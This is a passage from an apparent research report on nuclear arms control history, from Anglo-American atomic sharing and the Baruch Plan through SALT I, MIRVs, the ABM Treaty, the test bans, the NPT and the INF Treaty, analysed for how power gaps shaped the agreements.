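Britain tested a fission bomb in October 1952 and hydrogen bombs in 1957. Britain and the United States signed a narrow agreement on atomic information in June 1955, followed by the broader Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958. *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy for mutual defense* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1959) commits each party to share classified information that the other needs to improve its design and manufacture of atomic weapons, once the party holding the information judges this necessary. The United States also agreed to sell Britain a complete nuclear propulsion plant for a submarine, with fuel for ten years. Neither country could transfer finished weapons, a ban that the Non-Proliferation Treaty later applied to all its nuclear-armed members.

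The preamble gives as one reason for the agreement that both countries had made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". Congress had just amended American law to allow this kind of sharing, but only with allies that had made such progress. Britain still had far fewer weapons than the United States, but it had caught up in the knowledge of how to make them, which was what the two countries' dealings were about. Refusing to share could no longer keep Britain from having the bomb and would only make an ally pay to discover things the Americans already knew. British designers also now had results of their own to trade.

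Catching up was probably not enough by itself to win Britain the agreement, since it came nearly six years after the first British test. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 made American leaders keener to pool scientific work with allies. The agreement also applies only while both countries belong to a common defence arrangement, in practice NATO, so a rival that had made the same technical progress would not have received the same offer.

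The 1958 agreement is still in force. The two countries have amended it ten times, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S.-UK Mutual Defense Agreement fact sheet* (2024), and the latest amendment removed a ten-year limit on transfers of material and equipment. *UK, U.S. Seek Indefinite Extension of Nuclear Cooperation Pact* (Kuramitsu, 2024) links that change to what both governments saw as rising threats.

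The Hyde Park note lasted less than two years in practice, although both it and the 1958 agreement say that they continue until the parties end them together. The 1958 agreement does let either side end information sharing after ten years, or at five-year intervals after that, by giving a year's notice. Each side may also refuse any transfer it considers an unreasonable risk. The agreement that survived was therefore the weaker commitment on paper, but Congress backed it and Britain had something to offer.

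### The order of steps in the Baruch Plan

The McMahon Act had tied sharing to international safeguards, and the American proposal for those safeguards was already before the United Nations. In March 1946 a group of expert advisers that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had drafted a scheme, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, to put all dangerous atomic work under an international body. Truman then appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to present a plan, and Baruch toughened it. His speech of 14 June 1946, in the Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), left the exact stages for negotiation but made their general order clear:

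1. States agree on a charter for an International Atomic Development Authority, including its stages and the punishments for violators.
2. The Authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium and brings them under its control.
3. It takes over the management of every plant that makes dangerous amounts of fissionable material, and licenses and inspects other atomic work.
4. Punishments take effect, and no member of the Security Council can use its veto to protect a violator.
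5. Once this system is working, the United States stops making bombs, disposes of those it has and gives the Authority full information on how to produce atomic energy.

The Soviet Union would therefore have disclosed its resources and given up control of its plants before the United States gave up any bombs. The American stockpile grew from 9 warheads in 1946 to 170 in 1949, according to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*. If the first four steps had taken three years and the United States had kept building at its actual pace, it would have had 170 bombs when it was due to disarm, while the Soviet Union would have had none and no lawful way to make one.

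The United States could also have stopped carrying out the plan partway. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the country would have given up little in the early stages. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, made the same criticism at the time. He said that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the plan required it to show both before the United States decided whether to continue.

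Finishing all five steps would have narrowed the American lead over the Soviet Union but not ended it. Baruch kept the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of spreading the Authority's plants around the world, so that no country would hold them all if the system collapsed. He thought a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, while one that seized an Authority plant might need only twelve months. But the Soviet Union would still have started behind in a race after a collapse, because only the Americans and their wartime partners would have had people who had built a bomb.

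The Americans had reasons for this order. They were rapidly demobilising their army while Soviet troops remained in Europe, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *International Control* explains that they would not give up their atomic deterrent without adequate controls. The fight over the veto made less sense. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and others pointed out that the only real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty would be war, which no veto could prevent.

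### The Soviet answer

Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban the production, storage and use of atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months. Within six months each would pass its own laws to punish violators. The draft convention provided for no international inspection, and the Security Council veto would remain. Only the United States had atomic weapons to destroy, and a Soviet programme could have continued in secret after the American bombs were gone.

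Cables from Stalin's files, examined by the historian David Holloway in *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020), show that the Soviet position shifted once it began to look bad. In October 1946 a scientific adviser warned that the delegation appeared to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a call for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In June 1947 Soviet diplomats went further and proposed regular inspections of mines and plants, with special inspections where cheating was suspected. But they still wanted a separate convention to ban the weapons first, with the details of control settled later.

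By then the plan had no chance of being adopted. The UN's atomic energy commission had approved Baruch's proposals at the end of December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but everyone understood that the Soviet Union would veto them in the Security Council. Zaidi and Dafoe find that American officials had lost hope by the middle of 1946 and carried on mainly for propaganda.

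The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, which surprised most American planners. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but more influential people disagreed. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union lacked both the necessary industry and high-grade uranium. A country that expects to stay ahead for a long time has little reason to make concessions in exchange for its rival's restraint, so overestimating the American lead made a generous American offer less likely.

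### Could any offer have worked?

One historian whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite puts the cost of the Soviet bomb above that of the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet program employed about one in every 400 Soviet citizens. Both sides could have gained from a deal in which the Soviet Union didn't build the bomb, saved that money, and received something in return. Spaniel (2015), in *Arms Negotiation, War Exhaustion, and the Credibility of Preventive War*, tries to explain why they didn't make one.

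His answer depends on when the United States could credibly threaten a preventive war. In the late 1940s Americans had just fought a world war and did not want another. The government also had few bombs and poor information about Soviet targets. Generals such as Curtis LeMay and Carl Spaatz favoured using force to keep the bomb from the Soviet Union, but the government was not prepared to do so. The Soviet Union could therefore build its own bomb without much fear of attack.

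While the United States was still recovering from the war, Stalin had the "window of opportunity" described in Spaniel's general model. If he had accepted concessions and held off building a bomb, the United States would have recovered within a few years and could then have threatened to attack any new Soviet programme. He therefore could not count on the concessions lasting.

Inspection would have made this worse. Zaidi and Dafoe note that inspectors could have made a preventive strike easier by revealing the locations of Soviet mines and plants. The Baruch Plan put that disclosure near the start. If Spaniel is right, the verification the Americans needed to trust a deal would also have let them safely stop honouring it sooner.

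It is harder to show that the American threat would have become credible, because the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, before anyone could find out. As evidence that American resolve recovered, Spaniel points to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when Kennedy was willing to risk war with the Soviet Union. But the crisis came sixteen years after Baruch's speech and involved a Soviet Union that already had nuclear weapons, so it is weak evidence of what Truman or Eisenhower would have done to a Soviet Union without them. Stalin's expectations matter more for the argument, and Spaniel maintains that Stalin knew American pressure would grow.

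Many historians think the terms hardly mattered. Stalin launched his crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. He does not seem to have feared an arms race, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would probably have changed nothing.

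The programme's early start fits both accounts, because Spaniel's argument also implies that the Soviet Union should have started at once. The accounts differ over what would have happened if the United States had offered substantial concessions that began immediately and continued for as long as the Soviet Union held back. Spaniel's model requires such an offer, but nobody made one. Baruch promised American disarmament at the end of a long process, along with help with peaceful atomic energy. From what is known of Stalin, he would probably have accepted immediate concessions and gone on building in secret. Spaniel's reasoning is more persuasive as an explanation of why a less suspicious ruler in the same position might also have refused Baruch's offer.

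Fearon offers another reading of the early Cold War arms competition, in which each side held out for better terms because it would have to live with them for so long. That fits the quarrel over stages, since the side that moved first might have stayed behind for decades. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that the United States and the Soviet Union could have found a symmetrical bargain more easily if they had been equals in both nuclear and conventional forces. Catching up did make a bargain easier for Britain to reach, although Britain was an American ally.

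### Coding the two dealings

The outcome categories were designed for limits on weapons, so "broken openly" here means that the United States stopped sharing without using the exit clause in the Hyde Park note. Under the rule for agreements with several outcomes, the arrangement with Britain counts as revised by consent, because the 1958 terms came after Britain had caught up. But the United States broke the arrangement in 1946, when its lead was largest, so Britain's catching up can't explain the breach.

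| Dealing | Who led, and by what measure | What each side conceded | Did the gap close? | What happened | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic sharing with Britain, from 1943 | United States, in plants, materials and engineering knowledge | Britain paused its programme and sent its scientists; the United States promised continued sharing and a British say over use | Yes, in the ability to build fission and hydrogen bombs, by 1957; not in numbers | Broken openly by the leader, 1946; revised by consent, 1948 and 1958 | Secrecy from Congress, fear of leaks, talks on international control; later Sputnik and NATO |
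| Baruch and Gromyko plans, 1946 | United States, in bombs and economic strength; conventional forces were roughly even | Nothing, since each side wanted the other to move first | Yes, in the ability to build a fission bomb, in August 1949; not in numbers | Never concluded | Stalin's aims, American overconfidence, disputes over Europe and Iran |

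## SALT I, multiple warheads and missile defence

In 1964 the Soviet Union rejected an American proposal to freeze the number of nuclear missiles, because a freeze would have preserved American superiority. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) finds that Soviet leaders wanted to negotiate only after reaching parity. They had nearly reached it when the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969.

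On 26 May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow, together known as SALT I. The Interim Agreement capped missile launchers for five years at unequal levels. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited both countries' missile defences equally and had no end date. The Soviet Union soon caught up in multiple-warhead technology, which the Interim Agreement did not cover. The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

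### Several warheads on one missile

The Interim Agreement counted launchers, meaning underground silos and the missile tubes on submarines. Satellites could photograph both, so neither country had to admit inspectors, and each promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I (Interim Agreement)* explains. But satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried.

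The submarine ceilings below come from Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, and the land-based ceilings come from the U.S. Department of Defense's official history, *SALT II*. The warhead figures come from a June 1972 letter by Alexander Haig, a White House official, which Kieninger found.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers | 656 | 740 |
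| Total launchers | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Warheads, approximately | 5,900 | 3,700 |

By dismantling older launchers, the United States could raise its ceiling on submarine missile launchers to 710, and the Soviet Union could raise its ceiling to 950. The Soviet Union had 38% more launchers, but the United States had about 59% more warheads. The United States also had more long-range bombers, which the agreement did not limit.

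The American lead in warheads came from MIRVs, or multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles. A missile with MIRVs releases several warheads in flight, each aimed at a different target. The United States could therefore double or triple the warheads on its land-based missiles without building new silos.

MIRVs also made striking first more tempting. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and an attacker must aim two warheads at a silo to be confident of destroying it. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires everything destroys 500 missiles and has none left, while its victim has 500. If each missile carries ten, the attacker can target all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep 800 in reserve, so having equal numbers of launchers does not remove the advantage of striking first.

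### The ban that was never tried

President Johnson approved the American MIRV programme in 1965, partly as a way to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, and flight tests began in August 1968. In the spring of 1969 Gerard Smith, who headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and would lead the SALT delegation, proposed that both countries "stop where we are". They would freeze their launchers and ban both MIRVs and missile defences. Smith thought the Soviets might stop their own missile build-up only in return for a halt to MIRV testing. His agency predicted that the largest Soviet missile, the SS-9, could carry eight warheads by 1978.

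A ban on multiple warheads (MIRVs) would have been much easier to check before testing was finished. Satellites and radar could detect flight tests, so the two countries could have monitored a test ban without inspectors. Once a country had finished testing, it could put MIRVs in ordinary silos, where they would be indistinguishable from single warheads in satellite images. The United States finished its tests in the summer of 1970.

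At Helsinki in 1969, Nixon did not let his delegation raise MIRVs or explore Soviet views on them, and the Soviet delegation did not bring them up either. In April 1970, under pressure from Congress, the United States proposed a ban on MIRV testing and deployment, but not production, to be verified by on-site inspections. The Soviet Union responded by proposing a ban on production and deployment, but not testing, with no inspections. Each government exempted the activity it most needed, since the Americans had nearly finished testing and the Soviets had not begun.

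The participants later disagreed about why nothing came of this. The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, wrote in his memoirs that the Americans had MIRVs ready and so "did not exert themselves" to discuss them. He said the American negotiators concealed their reluctance by demanding inspections that they knew Moscow would refuse. He also recalled that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had joked that the Soviets were clever to suggest banning something only the Americans had. The arms control analyst Michael Krepon quotes this passage in Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) and adds that the American conditions were harsher than Dobrynin remembered, since they included inspections of anti-aircraft missiles and the dismantling of early-warning radars.

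In a 1983 essay for *Time*, *A New Approach to Arms Control*, Kissinger wrote that the administration did not want to give up its one funded programme for countering the Soviet build-up, and that it doubted Soviet missiles would become accurate enough to threaten American ones in the foreseeable future. He also said that the Soviets had "ignored our hints" to discuss a ban.

The documents mostly support Dobrynin. Nixon privately called MIRVs the one issue on which "we really want to hold the line", and Kieninger concludes that Kissinger added the inspections to make sure the Soviets would say no. If Kissinger dropped hints, he did so while the official delegation had orders to keep quiet. But Dobrynin's account omits that the Soviets made no MIRV proposal of their own until April 1970.

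Kissinger's second reason is hard to reconcile with a July 1970 memo, cited by Krepon, in which he explained to Nixon how Soviet MIRVs would endanger American land-based missiles. Perhaps he saw the danger but thought it was distant. He told reporters in 1974 that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully. His point about funding is stronger, since Congress was hostile to new weapons during the Vietnam War.

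Nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have agreed to Smith's proposal, because Nixon forbade him to make it. In Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), Krepon argues that hard-liners in both capitals thought MIRVs necessary. He also quotes William Hyland, a Kissinger aide, who called the failure to ban MIRVs a "truly fateful decision". Even Hyland doubted that Nixon could have made the Pentagon accept a MIRV ban and tight limits on missile defence, and then persuaded the Soviets to agree. So we can say only that the United States made no serious attempt at a ban while one would still have been easy to verify.

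Nixon and Kissinger refused this deal mainly because they did not want limits on the United States, whereas the leader in Powell's model refuses because it does not trust the laggard's future promises. Kissinger told senators in June 1972 that the United States would keep its lead in warheads throughout the agreement, even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs. Nixon and Kissinger overestimated how long the American advantage would last, as General Groves had in the 1940s.

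### Soviet MIRVs and the Minuteman force

The Soviet Union successfully tested its first MIRV in August 1973, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. Kieninger dates the first deployments to 1974. By 1975 the Soviet Union had deployed the SS-18, a successor to the SS-9 that could carry ten warheads. The Soviet land-based force was gaining about 500 warheads a year.

American officials worried most about the 1,000 Minuteman missiles, which made up almost all of the country's land-based force. If the Soviet Union put ten warheads on each of its 313 heavy missiles, it would have 3,130 warheads, about three for every Minuteman silo. In the autumn of 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told colleagues that accurate Soviet warheads could destroy 90% of the Minuteman force.

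This would still have left the United States with its submarines and bombers. But Schlesinger considered the Minuteman the only American weapon suited to limited nuclear strikes, because it was accurate and crews could retarget it quickly. He worried that without it, a president might have to choose between attacking Soviet cities and doing nothing.

The danger was probably smaller than he thought. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had earlier judged that a first strike with the SS-9 would be extremely difficult, if not impossible. Pavel Podvig, a historian of Soviet nuclear forces, concludes in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) that the United States seriously overestimated Soviet land-based missiles and that the vulnerability never existed. The Soviets had a similar fear. Former officials recalled in interviews that American silos looked so poorly protected that the Soviet high command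 took the missiles in them for first-strike weapons (National Security Archive, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*). But American negotiators in the 1970s had only their own estimates to go on, which made them eager to limit MIRVs.

### From unequal ceilings to equal ones

By 1973 the United States had little to offer in return for limits on Soviet multiple warheads (MIRVs). That May, Kissinger proposed a freeze that would have left the United States with MIRVs on its land-based missiles and the Soviet Union with none. Brezhnev flatly rejected it. Kissinger privately called the American position on MIRVs so cynical that he was embarrassed to present it.

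In March 1974 Brezhnev offered to extend the Interim Agreement by three years, to 1980. The Americans refused because an extension would not restrain the new Soviet missiles. In June Nixon proposed a two-year extension that would allow the United States 1,100 MIRV launchers and the Soviet Union 700, but the Soviets refused.

Brezhnev had insisted since March on equal limits on MIRVs, where the Soviet Union was behind, while the United States wanted equal limits on total launchers, where it was behind. When the Senate approved the Interim Agreement in September 1972, it had adopted an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson requiring that future agreements not leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union.

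At Vladivostok in November 1974, Brezhnev and the new American president, Gerald Ford, agreed to limit each side to a combined 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers. Up to 1,320 of each side's missile launchers could carry MIRVs. The Soviet Union had deployed its first MIRVs only that year, but the American lead no longer gained the United States better terms, which is parity in the sense used here.

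The United States had no plans to use its full allowance. Kissinger told Ford that American programmes came to 1,976 launchers and that 200 extra Soviet launchers would give no meaningful advantage. But he thought an unequal total would be politically dangerous for Ford. A month before Vladivostok, Brezhnev had offered to accept an American right to 2,400 launchers if the United States promised not to exercise it. British officials had considered a very similar arrangement for Japan in the 1930s.

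The two governments meant to turn the Vladivostok terms into a treaty in 1975, but American development of long-range cruise missiles became an obstacle. The Soviet Union had no comparable programme, and Dobrynin complained that the American position would allow 11,000 "free warheads" outside the ceiling. The Americans wanted to count the Soviet Backfire bomber, which Moscow said was not built for intercontinental missions. The United States had already suffered from leaving MIRVs unlimited, yet it was again reluctant to limit a weapon in which it led.

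The Interim Agreement expired in October 1977 without a replacement, but both governments said they would continue to observe it while they negotiated. In June 1979 President Carter and Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty, which built on the Vladivostok ceilings. Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, and the treaty never entered into force. Both countries still broadly observed its limits until 1986, when President Reagan announced that the United States would no longer be bound by them. Later treaties, including New START, limited warheads as well as launchers.

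### Did the Interim Agreement favour the Soviet Union?

Paul Nitze, the Pentagon's representative on the SALT delegation, was the best-informed American critic. He wanted to limit throw weight, the total payload that a country's missiles can carry. Soviet missiles were larger, so they could eventually carry more MIRVs or bigger ones. Nitze argued that the Interim Agreement preserved an advantage that would grow as Soviet technology improved, because it allowed the Soviet Union more launchers and let it keep all its heavy missiles. He thought that even if Soviet leaders were not planning a first strike, they would take more risks in a crisis if they expected the United States to back down.

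Nitze also objected to the idea of an interim deal. *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of him, reports that he warned the deputy defense secretary, David Packard, that if the agreement's terms had become unfavourable by the time it expired, the United States might be unable to negotiate better ones. He expected Congress to treat the arms race as over and cut the programmes that gave American negotiators leverage.

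Kissinger replied in his 1983 essay that the Pentagon had chosen the American totals long before the talks. The United States had no programme to build more launchers, while the Soviet Union was adding 200 to 300 missiles a year. A freeze therefore stopped Soviet construction without blocking anything the United States had planned to build. Cameron agrees that this was the best deal available to Nixon, given that Congress opposed new weapons.

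That defence works for 1972, but it relied on the American lead in warheads offsetting the Soviet lead in launchers. The United States still had more warheads after Vladivostok, as Kissinger had predicted, but it no longer had the only MIRVs. Nitze foresaw this more clearly than Kissinger. His remedy was less convincing, because it required the Soviet Union to scrap missiles it had just built. He told Nixon in 1970 that he was "not at all sure" such reductions were negotiable. By then he had also turned against a MIRV ban, after first supporting one, although MIRVs were what made the heavy missiles so threatening.

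### One treaty, three purposes

The ABM Treaty barred both countries from defending their whole territory against missiles. Each could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a missile field, with 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 they cut this to one site each. The Soviet Union already had a defence around Moscow when the talks began, but Pentagon leaders believed that American electronics and computing would eventually produce a much better system.

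In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) distinguishes three reasons for limiting weapons. People who want disarmament hope to shrink arsenals and weaken the interests that promote them. Supporters of stability want to restrict weapons that reward a first strike. Others seek advantage, by limiting a rival more than their own country or by steering competition towards their country's strengths. Maurer argues that the ABM Treaty served all three purposes, for different people and at different times.

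Smith and Secretary of State William Rogers supported the treaty for the sake of stability. They feared that if one country could shield itself from retaliation, it might be tempted to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to get through the shield.

Packard and Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, wanted an advantage over the Soviet Union. They had hoped for twelve American missile defence sites, but in August 1969 the Senate approved the first phase of the system only on the vice president's tie-breaking vote. Congress seemed unlikely to pay for more, so they decided to hold the Soviet Union to the level that Congress would fund. When the Senate later seemed more willing to fund the system, the Pentagon proposed four American sites for every Soviet one. American negotiators eventually reduced this to two for one, but the Soviets insisted on equal numbers, and Nixon concluded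 that they would accept nothing else.

The officials who wanted advantage secured the right to test some systems and to continue research on more advanced ones. They also secured a clause letting either country withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. Smith's camp and the Soviet delegates thought the clause unnecessary. In the 1980s supporters of disarmament also came to value the treaty, because deep cuts in missiles seemed safer if neither country had a defence that could stop the remaining ones.

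*Negotiating Primacy* (2025) finds similarly mixed motives behind START I, the 1991 treaty that reduced strategic weapons. Both governments justified the treaty as a way to promote stability, but they used rival ideas of stability to advance their own aims.

### Why it lasted and why the United States left

The ABM Treaty outlived the Interim Agreement by twenty-five years. Maurer credits the range of people who found it useful, an explanation that fits American behaviour better than Soviet behaviour. Technology also helped, because an attacker with MIRVs could overwhelm any defence that either country knew how to build. In Fearon's terms, the yearly benefit from cheating was low. The treaty also set the same ceiling for both countries, so neither government had an unequal share to resent.

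The treaty survived serious disputes. The Reagan administration wanted to develop new kinds of missile defence under its Strategic Defense Initiative, so it argued that the treaty allowed tests which others thought it banned. But the technology was not ready when Reagan left office. The Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not permit one. It admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar.

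By the late 1990s many American conservatives thought interceptors were ready for serious testing, and smaller states were developing missiles that even a limited defence might stop. President Clinton tried to amend the treaty to allow new American deployments, but Russia refused. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal, which took effect in June 2002.

Russia's decline probably made that decision easier. In 1972 the treaty restrained a Soviet Union that was already building defences and could outspend a reluctant Congress. By 2001 Russia could not afford a nationwide defence, so the treaty mainly restrained the United States. Russia would also have struggled to answer an American withdrawal with a large build-up. A country whose lead has grown can have the same reason to leave an agreement as one that has caught up, because either might now do better without it.

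Maurer puts more weight on better technology and the threat from smaller states. These factors explain why the United States wanted defences, and Clinton's attempt to amend the treaty suggests that the pressure came from both Democrats and Republicans. But these factors don't fully explain why Bush was willing to leave the treaty when Russia refused to change its terms. The causes are hard to separate because Russia weakened in the same decade that interceptors improved. The officials who had insisted on the withdrawal clause always saw the treaty as temporary, and Maurer calls its end in some ways the natural result of their approach.

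### Coding the agreements

The table treats the MIRV ban separately because the two countries exchanged proposals for it but never agreed on it. It omits SALT II, which they signed after they had reached parity.

| Agreement | Who led, and by what measure | What each side conceded | Did the gap close? | What happened | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed MIRV ban, 1970 | United States, in tested MIRVs | Nothing | Yes, in the ability to build MIRVs, by 1974 | Never concluded | Pentagon opposition, hostility to other new weapons in Congress, doubtful Soviet interest |
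| Interim Agreement, 1972 | United States, in warheads, MIRVs and bombers; Soviet Union, in launchers and throw weight | The Soviet Union stopped adding launchers beyond its ceilings; the United States accepted lower ceilings | Yes, in MIRV technology and bargaining power, by 1974; not in total warheads | Kept until it expired in 1977, then observed informally | The agreement left MIRVs and new missile designs free |
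| ABM Treaty, 1972 | United States, in technology; Soviet Union, in defences already built | Both gave up nationwide defences | No; the American lead grew after the Soviet collapse | Ended by notice from the United States, 2001, with effect from 2002 | Better interceptors, missiles in smaller states, a new administration |

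## Late nuclear powers and the treaties they stayed out of

Washington and Moscow could settle SALT I between themselves because no other country had an arsenal close to theirs. France and China, which built the bomb after the two superpowers did, refused for years to join treaties that would have restricted their weapons programs. They signed a full test ban only after finishing their own tests. China has still never accepted a ceiling on its warheads or missiles, and the growth of its arsenal has made limits between the United States and Russia harder to keep.

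### The test bans

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. The rule was the same for every member, but it burdened newcomers more because underground tests are harder and more expensive. By the end of 1962 the United States had carried out about 300 tests and the Soviet Union more than 200, while France had carried out fewer than ten and China none.

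Five days before the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, the Chinese government called it "a big fraud to fool the people of the world". China accused the three powers of trying to "consolidate their nuclear monopoly" while they went on testing underground, and proposed that all countries destroy their nuclear weapons instead. China exploded its first bomb less than fifteen months later.

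China had reason to be suspicious. During the negotiations President Kennedy told his envoy, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. Kennedy was gentler with France, hinting at technical help that would make atmospheric tests unnecessary, but President de Gaulle turned him down.

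| | France | China |
|---|---|---|
| First test | February 1960 | October 1964 |
| Last test in the atmosphere | September 1974 | October 1980 |
| Joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1992 | March 1992 |
| Last test of any kind | January 1996 | July 1996 |
| Signed the comprehensive test ban | September 1996 | September 1996 |
| Tests in the atmosphere | 50 | 23 |
| All tests | 210 | 45 |

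France and China never signed the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, though both eventually observed its main rule, the ban on testing in the atmosphere. France moved its tests underground after Australia and New Zealand brought cases against it at the International Court of Justice.

Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans every nuclear explosion, began in January 1994. China tested six more bombs during the negotiations. France broke its own moratorium to carry out six tests between September 1995 and January 1996, saying that the results would let it maintain its weapons by computer simulation. Both countries signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature. Outside pressure partly explains the timing, since the non-nuclear states had demanded a test ban by 1996 when they agreed to make the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent. But it doesn't explain why both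 countries tested so soon before signing, which left them with less to lose from a ban.

The 1996 test-ban treaty has never entered into force, because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, points out that the United States has complied with the treaty since the Senate rejected it, and accuses American adversaries of running active test programmes. American officials allege that China has resumed testing, and the two governments have discussed the charge quietly during 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026) reports that China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told a United Nations committee in October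 that states must honour the moratorium on testing.

### A gap fixed by date

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, permanently treats its members unequally. It recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if that country exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China qualify. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, the treaty protects their access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Any member can leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

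China denounced the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory for more than two decades, although it qualified for the treaty's privileged category of nuclear-weapon states. When it joined in 1992, it gained formal recognition of that status and accepted no limit on its arsenal.

Most of the countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons have kept their promise not to build them, including some that could have done so long ago. West Germany and Japan had the necessary industry by the 1970s, but American protection gave them much of the security that a bomb would have provided. The United States could also threaten to withdraw that protection, as it did when South Korea tried to buy a plant for extracting plutonium in the mid-1970s. Members also benefited from access to civilian reactors, and inspections gave them some assurance that their neighbours weren't building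 weapons either.

This is close to Spaniel's bargain, in which the leader keeps making concessions and the weaker side keeps the ability to build weapons. In October, Li complained that an unnamed non-nuclear state, evidently Japan, stores large amounts of plutonium with no credible civilian use. That stock worries China, but it also gives the United States a reason to keep protecting Japan. The treaty looks more effective than it is, because many members never wanted a bomb and gave up little by renouncing it.

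India fought a border war with China in 1962, and China tested a nuclear bomb two years later. India sought security guarantees from the great powers but got none it trusted. It refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would have given it a permanently lower status than China. Pakistan would not sign unless India did, so neither country broke the treaty by testing. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and tested weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan responded with its own tests later that month.

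North Korea did join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in 1985, but it then lost much of its protection as Moscow and Beijing opened diplomatic relations with South Korea between 1990 and 1992. In 1992 inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium. It gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, suspended the notice a day before it took effect, and in January 2003 claimed that it needed only one more day to leave. It tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors caught the cheating early, but nobody found a lasting way to induce or compel compliance.

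*Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) observes that other members did not rush to follow North Korea out of the treaty. Still, the benefits that keep states in it now look less secure. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks armaments, reports in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that Germany and other European states want to supplement American nuclear protection with French and British arrangements. In May 2026 the treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, called this a blow to the treaty's "grand bargain", in which other states forgo nuclear weapons while the nuclear powers move towards disarmament.

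### The INF Treaty and the missiles it did not cover

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the United States and the Soviet Union from having ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The treaty did not bind China, which later built a large force of missiles in this range.

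In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Russia denied it and said American launchers in Romania broke the treaty. In February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice that it would withdraw, and the treaty ended that August.

Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, blames Russia's violation for the end of the INF Treaty. He is a former deputy under secretary of defense and a strong sceptic of arms control, but America's NATO allies also accepted that Russia had violated the treaty. But a violation does not have to end a treaty. Egel and Vaynman note that the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty and kept negotiating new treaties despite Soviet violations. It also stayed in the INF Treaty for five years after accusing Russia of violating it.

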